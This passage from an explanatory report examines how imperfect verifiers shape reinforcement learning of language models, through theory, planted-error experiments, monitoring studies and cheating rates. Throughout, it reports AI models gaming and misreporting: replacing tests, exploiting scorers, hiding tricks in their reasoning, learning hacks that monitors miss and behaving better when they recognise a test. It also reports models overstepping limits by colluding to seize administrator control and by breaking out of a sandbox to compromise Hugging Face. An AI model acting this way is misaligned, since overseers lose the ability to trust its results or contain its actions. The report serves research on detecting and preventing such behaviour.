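A designer may therefore do better by rewarding a measurable goal less. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take this idea from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who used the example of teachers. Paying teachers according to test scores may lead them to neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary can be better. In the customer list example, a large bonus for speed might produce a fast program that nobody at the shop can maintain. The model that answered "config" when asked to explain some code made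 a similar trade-off.

Human contracts work despite their gaps partly because law and social norms fill them. Suppose a worker is paid a fixed sum for every box she carries across a room, and a vase is in the way. She will walk around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. Lawyers would say the contract has an implied term against breaking it. A robot rewarded only for each box it carries across would knock the vase over.

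Adding a penalty for broken vases wouldn't solve the general problem, because the right action depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, the vase hardly matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose building systems that can work out what the people around them would approve of, as the worker does. They didn't test this proposal.

### What a model's grasp of intent can add

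Today's language models know a lot about vases and customers, and they often infer what a request leaves out. A model that fills these gaps sensibly might do good work even with an incomplete verifier. But a model can know what someone wants without acting on it. For example, o3 exploited METR's scorer and then acknowledged that the user hadn't intended this.

A designer can put the same knowledge into the verifier by using a language model as the judge. This should help most with ambiguity and unstated context, where a well-informed reader can often work out the answer. It helps less with open texture, where the shop has not yet decided on an answer, as with the two Anas. Krentsel and colleagues add that a model trained on people's past judgments may match all of them and still diverge from people's judgment on the next case.

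They place this within their two-gap framework. A developer or an AI agent revises a program until an evaluator accepts it. The evaluator checks the program against written requirements, using a model of the environment (a set of assumptions about the conditions in which the program will run). The two gaps are possible differences between the requirements and what people want, and between the model and the real world. The table applies both gaps to the customer list, along with a third that they treat separately.

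| Gap | What differs | Example | Can a proof close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement gap | What people want and the written requirements | Nobody wrote down that a father and son share a name | No |
| Model gap | The assumed conditions and the real ones | The tests assume short lists, but the shop's list is too long for the computer's memory | No |
| Evaluation gap | The written requirements and what the evaluator enforces | The tests miss a program that fails on some ordinary lists | Yes, for fixed requirements and a fixed model |

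The key-value store had both main gaps. The requirements didn't say that it must preserve arbitrary data, and there was a model gap because the benchmark's values were predictable, unlike real ones. Less predictable values would have exposed the trick even if the requirement had still been missing. In another case, an optimiser had to balance traffic among the specialised parts of an AI model, called experts. It improved its score by sending some experts no traffic. The requirements didn't say that every expert should get some, so this failure could happen without a model gap.

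In a more serious case in July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its isolated environment during a cybersecurity test. It compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of the test's reference solutions. Krentsel and colleagues find both gaps in this case too. The task rewarded the model for obtaining solutions without requiring it to work them out inside the environment, and the evaluators had wrongly assumed that the environment was isolated.

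Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world, nobody can generally certify that either main gap is closed. One reason, which the Qwen team also gave, is that people discover some of what they want only by seeing what a program does. A manager may realise that large refunds need human approval only after an agent has paid one. Another reason is that listing every case in advance would take a complete description of the world, but any description is a model, and reasoning within it can't reveal what it omits. The argument concerns certification, so a gap may be very small or even absent even if nobody can prove it. Krentsel and colleagues also expect more capable agents to resolve the common omissions and leave the rare ones, such as whether a deleted file should stay deleted after someone restores a backup, but they give no experimental evidence for this.

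The framework is more useful for finding repairs than for deciding what counts as cheating. Krentsel and colleagues reserve the term "reward hacking" for exploits of the requirement gap or the model gap. The lookup table violates the written request on ordinary lists, which looks like an evaluation gap, so by this definition it wouldn't be reward hacking. But if the three test lists count as the model of the shop's data, the program exploits a model gap and is reward hacking. In both cases, the repair is to test the program on more varied lists.

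### Does the boundary have to hold everywhere?

The most practical reply to the argument from open texture is that a verifier only has to be correct on the outputs the policy will produce, not on every possible output.

A theorem by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, helps to test how far this reply can go. They compare a true reward with a proxy, the reward that training actually uses. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average true reward and the average proxy reward of a policy $\pi$. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

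$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A true reward and a proxy are a hackable pair if, for some two policies in the set under consideration, the true reward ranks one higher and the proxy ranks the other higher. If no two policies in the set meet this condition, the pair is unhackable.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It also assumes that the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that some policy's probabilities can shift a little in any direction without leaving the set. Under these assumptions, the two rewards in an unhackable pair must rank all the policies the same way, or at least one of them must give every policy the same score. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each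 state. If two such sums rank the policies differently and neither is constant, some small change in the policy will raise one and lower the other.

Suppose the policy can produce only a good program, the lookup table or nonsense. The true reward is 1 for the good program and 0 for the other two, but the tests also give the lookup table a 1.

| Policy | Good program | Lookup table | Nonsense | Average true reward | Average test reward |
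|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0.4 | 1.0 |

A change from A to B doubles the test reward but lowers the true reward, so the tests are a hackable proxy. The same tests are unhackable if the only policies available are the three that always produce the good program, always produce the lookup table, or always produce nonsense. The tests rank the good program level with the lookup table, and the true reward ranks the lookup table level with nonsense, but they never rank two of these policies in opposite orders.

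Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set containing at least two policies that behave differently has some unhackable proxy that isn't trivial and doesn't just copy the true ranking, but a designer's own proxy may not be one. Their example is a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean, rewarding it only for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but rewarding it only for the attic is hackable because the proxy then ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

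The theorem also weakens the objection that only likely outputs matter. It still applies when a designer considers only policies that score close to the maximum, because the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best score contains an open set. The designer has to restrict the policies further than that, or limit how hard training optimises the proxy.

Still, the theorem shows only that a hackable proxy allows a bad change, not that training will find it. It counts a tiny loss of true reward the same as a disastrous one, and it also counts reversals that nobody would worry about. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes could in theory solve climate change instead, which would earn a low proxy reward and a very high true one, but training is very unlikely to find that behavior.

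The theorem doesn't directly apply to language models. A neural network has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are possible texts, so the policies it can represent don't contain an open set in the required sense. Skalse and colleagues show that only some infinite sets without an open subset allow unhackable proxies. The customer-list example doesn't depend on this, because it only requires a network that can produce both A and B.

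Finally, the theorem assumes that an exact true reward exists. It would therefore apply even to a shop that had decided every question about its customers, if the verifier's ranking of policies differed at all from the ranking those decisions imply.

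## What happens in training when the boundary is drawn wrongly?

An imperfect verifier allows bad changes in the policy, but training may never produce them. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the outcome depends less on how often the verifier errs than on whether the policy can find the errors and trigger them repeatedly.

### Errors at random

Suppose a verifier accepts each bad output with probability $\rho^+$ (the false-positive rate) and refuses each good one with probability $\rho^-$ (the false-negative rate). A good output then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a bad one earns $\rho^+$. The difference is

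$$J = (1-\rho^-) - \rho^+ = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A perfect verifier has $J = 1$, and one that rewards outputs at random has $J = 0$. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$, so a good output's advantage exceeds a bad one's by $J/\sigma$ on average.

Take a policy that writes a good program in 40% of its attempts. With a perfect verifier, $\sigma = \sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6} \approx 0.49$, so good programs have an advantage of about +1.22 and bad ones −0.82. Now let the verifier accept 20% of bad programs and refuse 30% of good ones, which makes $J = 0.5$. The pass rate is still $0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.4$, so $\sigma$ doesn't change. But good programs now earn only 0.7 on average and bad ones earn 0.2, which gives average advantages of +0.61 and −0.41. The gap has halved. (Errors usually change the pass rate as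 well, and then the gap doesn't shrink by exactly $J$.)

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into an equation for $p$, the share of bad outputs that a policy gives for a prompt:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. Only $J$ can change the sign of the right-hand side. Bad outputs die out if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative. If $J$ is zero, the policy drifts. So as long as $J$ stays above zero, random errors should slow training without changing its final result. When Rad and colleagues added random errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learning to write Python, its accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

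Slower training still lowers the final score, because real runs stop after a fixed number of steps. Gupta and Joshi report that the model in this experiment scored 20.8 with clean rewards. At $J = 0.3$, it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. Other results in their survey fit the theory less well. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.02% on a set of competition problems when researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions ($J = 0.2$), close to its 75.85% with correct rewards. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed with 30% flipped, although its $J$ was higher (0.4).

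### Errors that the policy can learn

The derivation assumes that every bad output has the same chance of passing and that this chance never changes. The lookup table breaks both assumptions. Suppose 40% of a policy's programs are good, 59% are ordinary failures and 1% are lookup tables. If the verifier's only mistake is to accept the lookup tables, it accepts one bad program in 60, so $J \approx 0.98$ and the verifier looks almost perfect. But a lookup table passes every time, so its advantage is +1.20, the same as a good program's. As training makes lookup tables more common, the false-positive rate rises and $J$ falls.

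Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested such errors on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can always check. They started with an accurate verifier, added one kind of error to it, and trained two models for 500 steps. Before training, the Qwen model (1.7 billion parameters) solved 20.6% of the problems and the OLMo model (7 billion) solved 16.2%. The table shows their accuracy after training, in per cent.

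| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Refuses half of right answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Refuses right answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

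Accepting near misses stalled training. By about step 50 nearly every output passed, so the rewards within each group were equal and the policy had nothing more to learn from.

The two words had very different effects because the models wrote different kinds of answers around them. With "Certainly", the model opened with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. With "python", it wrote Python-like code that it couldn't run and put an arbitrary number in the answer box. Every right answer still passed in the "python" run, so $J$ could not fall below zero. If the errors had been random, accuracy would at worst have stayed the same, but the Qwen model's accuracy ended far below where it began.

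To predict such outcomes, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage of output $y$ under a perfect verifier. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger tend to be better than the rest. A separate model was then trained for each of about 60 three-word phrases, with a verifier that accepted any output containing the phrase. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

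| Phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

"Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt over and over without answering. "Let me verify" appeared with equally poor answers but was half as common, and it did almost no harm. It became rarer during training, and the model learned to solve the sums without it. The two phrases that appeared with good answers became more common along with those answers, and accuracy then levelled off.

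A trigger also does less damage when the verifier rewards it less reliably. When the verifier accepted "python" only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it and trained almost as well as with a clean verifier. This is probably because correct arithmetic is rewarded every time, so once the policy gets most sums right, an output that relies on the word receives less reward than its group's average. When the verifier accepted "python" 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. The policy escaped the exploit this way only with "python", though less reliable rewards also reduced the damage from "Certainly" and the near misses.

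Fewer errors didn't always mean less harm, either. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the verifier made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the OLMo model ended up worse, probably because the reward pushed it towards answers that were consistently too high or too low. A model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so the same loophole did it no harm. A designer who measures only the error rate before training therefore can't tell which errors will be harmful.

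Their planted errors are simpler than those of real verifiers, but policies have also learned to exploit real weaknesses. Huang and colleagues' policy learned to answer with a single "{", and Helff and colleagues' learned to list labels. Gupta and Joshi describe a run against a language-model judge in which 94.26% of outputs became the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers, so whether a policy finds the weakness depends partly on chance.

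Zhang found no such growth in false positives with incomplete test suites, and attributes this to the suites still separating right programs from wrong ones on average, which keeps $J$ well above zero. But the suites did this better on some tasks than on others. Nearly half of the reward they gave wrongly went to programs with real bugs, and Zhang could predict from the tests which tasks this would happen on.

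### A boundary drawn too tightly

A policy can often learn to avoid a false negative. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, rejecting answers that used a common formatting mark did almost no harm, because the models stopped using the mark. The researchers also tried a verifier that rejected every answer in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while the OLMo model fooled the language detector by filling its answers with repeated English words. These habits were pointless, but both models still improved at arithmetic after a delay.

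False negatives do more damage when training doesn't show the policy what to avoid. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer a large collection of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker marked 226,000 of the answers wrong, but two language models both judged 87,000 of those, or 38.5%, to be right. A manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. Answers were most often wrongly rejected because they or the key contained ordinary language, followed by differences in formatting and then in notation, such as an interval where the key had an inequality.

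The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were correct. $\rho^-$ instead measures the share of correct answers that the checker rejected, which is usually much lower. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers on a standard set of problems.

Early in training, the checker accepted no outputs for half of the prompts, while the language models found no correct output for only 35%. False negatives had therefore removed the learning signal from about 15% of the prompts. Many of these were hard prompts, on which a rare success is valuable. Xu and colleagues then trained a small model, also called TinyV, to recheck each output the checker rejected. The average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four benchmarks rose from 51.82% to 54.46%.

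Almost all of that gain came from one benchmark.

| Benchmark | Rules alone | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64% | 68.68% |
| MATH | 72.40% | 73.40% |
| AMC | 44.58% | 43.37% |
| Olympiad | 31.65% | 32.40% |

Xu and colleagues built HardVerify-Math from problems whose answers are hard to check, and they chose training problems on which the checker had made false negatives. The result therefore shows that repairing false negatives helps on the kind of problem where they occur, but it is weak evidence about other problems. Avoiding hard-to-check problems in training also has a drawback, since the same model scored only 53.01% on HardVerify-Math after training on a different collection with easily checked answers.

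A tight boundary might also make a policy's good solutions more alike, because training discourages every good solution the boundary excludes. Gupta and Joshi don't report measuring this effect directly. Their closest evidence is the models that stopped using English, but the language of an answer isn't a method of solving the problem.

To measure the effect, an experiment would need to compare the spread of solutions under the faulty verifier with the spread under an accurate one, because Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that variety falls even with a perfect verifier. If several kinds of solution are correct, training eventually settles on the one that the policy favoured at the start. Suppose the policy's programs for the customer list keep the first copies in 30% of attempts and sort the names in 20%. Under a verifier that accepts both, the first kind should slowly replace the second.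 If the tests required sorted names, the second kind would replace the first instead. The false negative would change which kind dominates, and perhaps how quickly, but one kind would dominate under either verifier.

Fixing the verifier late may not restore the kinds of solution that training has removed. In the same theory, training can reinforce only those the policy still produces, so a kind that has become very rare has few chances to recover.

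### A loophole that a model had to discover

In a small experiment on LeetCode programming problems, a policy discovered a loophole by itself. The verifier called a function named `run_tests()`, and the policy could replace that function by writing its own with the same name. The prompt mentioned the function but not the loophole. Before training, the policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, exploited the loophole, or tried to, in 0.09% of its attempts.

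The model learned to replace the tests after 80 to 100 steps of GRPO. By step 200, 79% of its programs on new problems passed only because they had replaced the tests. Another 14% solved the problem correctly and replaced the tests anyway. The same training without the loophole produced almost no hacking. Before training, the behaviour appeared about once in a thousand attempts, so an audit of a few hundred outputs might easily have missed it.

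The researchers then used several monitors to flag hacks, and compared penalizing the flagged programs with dropping them from the update. With a monitor that was always right, penalizing them kept hacking near zero and dropping them kept it at 0.9%. In both cases the model also solved more problems than it did when trained without the loophole, a result the researchers couldn't fully explain.

When the monitor made mistakes, penalizing flagged programs limited hacking better than dropping them from training. Across all the monitors, hacking ended above 20% in one run with penalties and in four runs where the researchers dropped the flagged programs. This is partly because some correct programs also replaced the tests. The monitor didn't flag them as hacks, so they kept earning reward, and the model learned to replace the tests more often. A penalty discourages this habit whenever it appears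 in a flagged program, whereas the model learns nothing from a dropped program. But penalties also fell on programs that weren't hacks, and the model learned slightly less programming as a result.

The pattern of a monitor's mistakes mattered here too. One monitor was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. It was right only about 80% of the time during training, but penalties based on it held the hacking rate at zero in every run. A monitor that was 90% accurate but made its mistakes at random let hacking through in one of three runs, for an average hacking rate of 15% across the three. With three runs per method, these comparisons are only suggestive.

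The researchers also tried telling the model during training that it was allowed to exploit the tests, hoping it would behave normally once the permission was removed. Without the permission, some runs showed little hacking, but others showed almost as much as if the researchers had done nothing.

### What else rewarded cheating teaches

Permission may be more useful for limiting how far the effects of cheating spread. In a 2025 study summarised by MIRI, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that a model that learned to reward hack became much more likely to misbehave in other ways. It deceived people, disrupted monitoring and sabotaged safety research. Later training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

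Changing the prompt worked better. If the training prompt says that reward hacking is acceptable, a model that hacks is following its instructions. MIRI's explanation is that training then reinforces only obedience, even if some of the instructions are dubious. The permission turns an off-task output into an honest attempt at a different task, without requiring changes to the verifier or the reward. MIRI adds that researchers don't understand well why this works, that later work has found gaps in it, and that Anthropic recommends it only alongside other protections.

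Forbidding the behaviour is a less reliable remedy. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four models on programming tasks with prompts that described three ways to fool the tests. The prompts ranged from requesting these tricks to prohibiting them. Prohibition delayed the hacking and made it less common, but all four models still learned it. Under the prohibitions, their written reasoning often hid the trick or presented it as legitimate. One model could still identify the tricks as reward hacks when asked, yet described its own use of them as preventing reward hacking.

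Two other results suggest that cheating can spread beyond the rewarded trick. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models trained on examples of fairly harmless hacks went on to commit hacks that required causing serious harm and evading oversight. The models were trained by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show how often RLVR would have the same effect. MIRI also reports a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that gave o3 conflicting beliefs about what people wanted and what the grader would reward. The model favoured what the grader would reward, and this preference grew stronger as training progressed.

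MIRI sees the same process in the events that led up to the Hugging Face break-in. For more than two months, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed when the system crashed in early July. The company revoked the access, repaired the flaws and continued training. Within days, the models had found another way to use the system. MIRI argues that training had reinforced the models' habit of working together to find exploits. The order of events fits this, though capable models might have found the second route without that habit.

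### How often released models cheat

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave frontier models new programming problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. On the hardest problems, nearly every model searched for the answer anyway, in the project's history, its stored files or elsewhere on the computer. Gui argues that they learned this in training environments where the answers did leak. This is plausible, since searching gained them nothing here, but outsiders can't inspect the training environments to check.

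The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios. The table combines four rates from the tracker's front page with four from the same test that the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

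| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven lowest places among the 20 tested. The spread suggests that developers' choices make a large difference, though the table can't show which ones.

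MIRI's September survey contains much higher rates for slightly older models on harder tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack an early version of one METR benchmark in about 80% of its attempts. The software company Cursor examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-Bench Pro and judged that in 63% of the successful ones, the model had found an existing solution instead of working one out. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. By contrast, a study of real coding sessions classed the misconduct as severe in nearly 2% of them, but it counted overstated success and weakened monitoring, which are different from passing a test dishonestly. MIRI finds no consistent relationship between capability and cheating, since the results depend on the benchmark and the developer.

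A low cheating rate on one test may not carry over to another. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie on Gray Swan's test, but peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Fable cheated in about 10% of attempts on a different, unfinished benchmark and Opus in about 30%. On one task, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut 34% of the time. When peralice told the model in the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. These results are quick and tentative, but they raise the possibility that some recent models cheat less on tests partly because they recognise that they are being tested.

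## How do designers correct the boundary as the model improves?

A shortcut that almost no output uses at the start of training can account for much of the reward a hundred steps later, so designers need to keep checking the verifier. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team argue that no fixed reward stays effective as the policy gets stronger, and that designers must keep rebuilding the verifier during training.

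The team judge a verifier by three criteria. It is scalable if it can cheaply score as many outputs as training requires. It is faithful if its scores reflect what the user wants, and robust if they still do so as a policy trains against it. The team think that most methods meet only two of these criteria. Tests are scalable and fairly robust, but they check only a small part of what the user wants. Language-model judges are scalable and assess more of what the user wants, but a stronger policy learns to fool them. Experts are faithful and robust, but they can't read millions of outputs. The lookup tables and edited tests described earlier suggest that this assessment overrates tests, which are robust only if the policy can't see or change them.

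### Removing tasks that can't give a fair reward

The team's programming tasks, like SWE-bench's, come from changes developers made to real projects. For each task, the team checks whether the instruction is clear enough to act on and whether the tests match it. One unclear instruction was only the words "do-while loop", but the tests also required a new operator. Another referred to a private Slack channel. Among the mismatched tasks, the instruction for one was to fix how a library loads, but its tests checked plasma physics. Another had a test that required a misspelled message.

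A language-model agent answers both questions after reading the project's files and running commands. It does this three times per task, and the majority verdict counts. The table compares its verdicts with those of human annotators, in per cent. Judging by the label names, precision appears to be the share of tasks the agent passed that were good, and recall the share of good tasks that it passed.

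| What the judge receives | Clear instruction: precision | Clear instruction: recall | Matching tests: precision | Matching tests: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task alone | 95.50 | 92.21 | 73.47 | 76.60 |
| The task and worked examples | 100.00 | 85.71 | 78.72 | 78.72 |
| The task, examples and reference patch | 100.00 | 83.12 | 75.93 | 87.23 |

The judge is much better at spotting unclear instructions than mismatched tests. On the reading above, about a quarter of the tasks it passes as well matched have tests that don't fit the instruction. Showing the judge the reference patch raises recall and lowers precision, but the percentages fit a sample with only 47 well-matched tasks, so a few verdicts could account for the difference. If the difference is real, it may be because a test looks more reasonable to a judge that has seen the solution it was written for. The *Beam Model Technical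 Report* explains that the company Reflection withheld the reference solution from one of its own reviews for this reason. The model being trained won't see that solution, so a reviewer who has seen it may overlook what the instruction leaves out.

The Qwen team found that a model trained on the filtered tasks did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro than one trained without the filter, and about as well on SWE-bench Verified. The team also found that bad tasks were much more common among those the model never solved, so a designer who picks tasks with low success rates because they look challenging will collect many broken ones.

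Reflection cut its pool from several million tasks to nearly one million. For software tasks, it used two agents that look for opposite faults. The ambiguity judge searches for reasonable solutions that the tests would reject and, where practical, writes and runs one. The verifier-strength judge lists the requirements before it sees the hidden tests, then tries to pass those tests with an incomplete program. Reflection also had an agent attack the verifiers of command-line tasks, and removed every task the agent managed to cheat on. Reflection then had a strong model attempt the tasks and dropped those the model never solved. The company acknowledges that this removes some very hard tasks along with broken ones.

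### Watching how the work was done

Good tests can't detect every shortcut. If an agent copies the developers' own fix from the internet, the patch is as good as an honest one. In the Qwen team's review of one model's attempts, 4.32% retrieved such a fix, and 72.34% of these passed, compared with 59.99% of all attempts. Unlike the tampering with tests described earlier, this behaviour was helping the model pass.

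The team therefore built a monitor that reads each whole attempt, including commands, network access, opened files and edits. Its list of shortcuts specifies, for each one, the evidence to look for, what the shortcut might reveal and how to respond. When an attempt matches an entry, the monitor lowers the reward for the tokens involved. After each stretch of training, another agent reads a new sample of attempts, mostly ones that passed or triggered the monitor, and adds any recurring new shortcut to the list.

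The table shows averages over three versions of SWE-bench, as percentages of all attempts. The third row is the sum of the first two.

| Outcome | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a listed shortcut ("clean") | 40.22 | 60.53 |
| Passed with a listed shortcut ("hacked") | 28.57 | 0.56 |
| All passes | 68.79 | 61.09 |
| Used a listed shortcut, whether or not it passed | 37.76 | 1.31 |

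A developer who compared only the overall pass rates would have chosen the model trained without the monitor. That model's pass rate stayed high during training, but its clean successes fell sharply near the end.

These results depend on the monitor's list of shortcuts, because the same monitor shaped the training and classifies successes as clean or hacked. A new shortcut that isn't on the list counts as clean, and penalising the listed ones pushes the policy towards it. The figures may also understate the first model's ability, because a success counts as hacked when the agent looks up a fix, even if it could have solved the problem anyway. To show how much of the 20-point gain is real, designers would need to test both models in an environment where none of the shortcuts work.

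Reflection uses a judge to deny reward to hacks that pass the tests. The judge reads only the final patch and the verifier's code, so it can catch stored answers but not a copied fix. To prevent copying, Reflection removes later versions of the code from each project's history. Reflection also monitors the model's written reasoning for signs of intended cheating, but keeps the result out of the reward so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its reasoning.

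Both companies changed their rules during training. Reflection updated its judge's instructions as the model found new hacks, and withdrew tasks where it saw them. It also checked for valid solutions that had been graded as wrong, by looking for identical or very similar patches with different grades and for hidden tests that required assumptions the task didn't support. Without this second check, a designer who corrects hacks will steadily tighten the boundary.

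### Judges that use the product

A web page can contain sensible code and still have a menu that doesn't open. The Qwen team first tried a judge that read the code, looked at screenshots and scored each page on about 26 points. It ranked eight models much as people did, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. But when comparing two pages, it agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. Training rewards individual outputs, so a judge can rank models well and still give a poor reward. Policies trained with judges of this kind also learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores.

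In the interactive judge, one model plans clicks, scrolls and form entries on the page, a browser carries them out, and another model scores the recording together with the code. Policies trained with this judge scored higher on new tasks, and the length of their code stayed stable. The team also used the judge to select the best of four outputs as training examples for a partly trained model, whose score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84.

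Adding a rule to a judge's prompt for every newly discovered exploit can make the judge less accurate overall. For tasks that involved writing a whole project, the team revised their judge's prompt to correct faults, such as the judge repairing code before grading it. The judge picked the version with the best test results in 57.9% of cases with the first revised prompt and in 67.4% with the fourth. The fifth prompt added long lists of forbidden commands and further rules, and the figure fell to 59.6%.

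### Users' reactions as reward

Users know what they want better than any judge does, but they seldom give scores. The Qwen team collected 125,528 working sessions between senior engineers at their company and a coding assistant. A language model labelled the engineers' reaction in each of 535,737 rounds, citing their words as evidence, and noted whether any complaint was fair. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the reactions were neutral, 20.0% negative and only 3.5% positive. Praise is rarer than complaints because people usually move on to the next request when something goes right.

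The team used the labels from these reactions directly to make praised stretches of work more likely and criticised ones less likely, and trained on the neutral stretches as ordinary examples. They did not train a reward model on the reactions, because a policy would learn to exploit the differences between that model and real users. The resulting model solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% after ordinary imitation of the same sessions. On an internal benchmark, the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. Discarding the criticised work instead lowered the average on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, probably because even a criticised attempt contains a good deal of useful programming.

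Models can also learn to exploit rewards based on users' live reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the software company Cursor trains its coding model on these reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor originally excluded attempts with invalid tool calls from training. The model learned to make such calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor then began to count invalid calls as failures. Later, the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. The amount of editing fell until Cursor changed the reward.

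The second repair was harder than the first because an invalid tool call is never useful, but a question can be what the task needs, as in the customer-list example. A designer who penalises every question also penalises the careful contractor. Jackson and colleagues treat each exploit as a bug report about the reward. That works for exploits that annoy users or show up in the company's statistics, but users may never notice a program that is wrong in a rare case.

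### Penalise the behaviour or repair the task?

The two main responses to a hack are to penalise outputs that use it and to change the task so that it no longer works. The effect of a penalty depends on its size. In the original group of eight programs, two good programs and the lookup table passed. If a judge catches the lookup table and the designer gives it a reward of 0, its advantage falls from +1.29 to −0.58, the same as that of the five failures. If the designer gives it −1 instead, its advantage falls to −1.88, while that of the failures is −0.21. A reward of −1 therefore separates off-task outputs from honest failures, but it also doubles the difference in reward between a hack that the judge catches and one that it misses.

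METR warned in 2025 that penalising a model for the hacks a monitor detects discourages those hacks but could encourage subtler ones. It suggested using the monitor to find exploits and then repairing the scoring program, without penalising the model.

The newest direct evidence largely supports the warning. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems where it could replace the tests, the same loophole as in the earlier LeetCode experiment, with ten runs per configuration. When they only penalised outputs flagged by a language-model judge or by a probe of the model's internal activity, most runs still ended in hacking, because the policy learned hacks that the monitor missed. Probe-based penalties had prevented hacking in all three runs of the earlier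 experiment, but that result doesn't hold for probes in general.

Accuracy before training was a poor guide to which monitors would work. Artificial monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time, with random errors, did as well as or better than real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. Against the 90% monitor, a hack earned an average reward of about 0.8 and an attempt to solve the problem earned about 1.25, so solving was the better strategy. A real monitor's mistakes follow a pattern, so the policy can learn them, just as it can learn a verifier's mistakes.

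A second judge that plays no part in the reward offers limited protection. In three of the runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%. On the same outputs, the accuracy of three other judges that the policy had never trained against fell by 30% to 34%, presumably because they shared some of the first judge's weaknesses.

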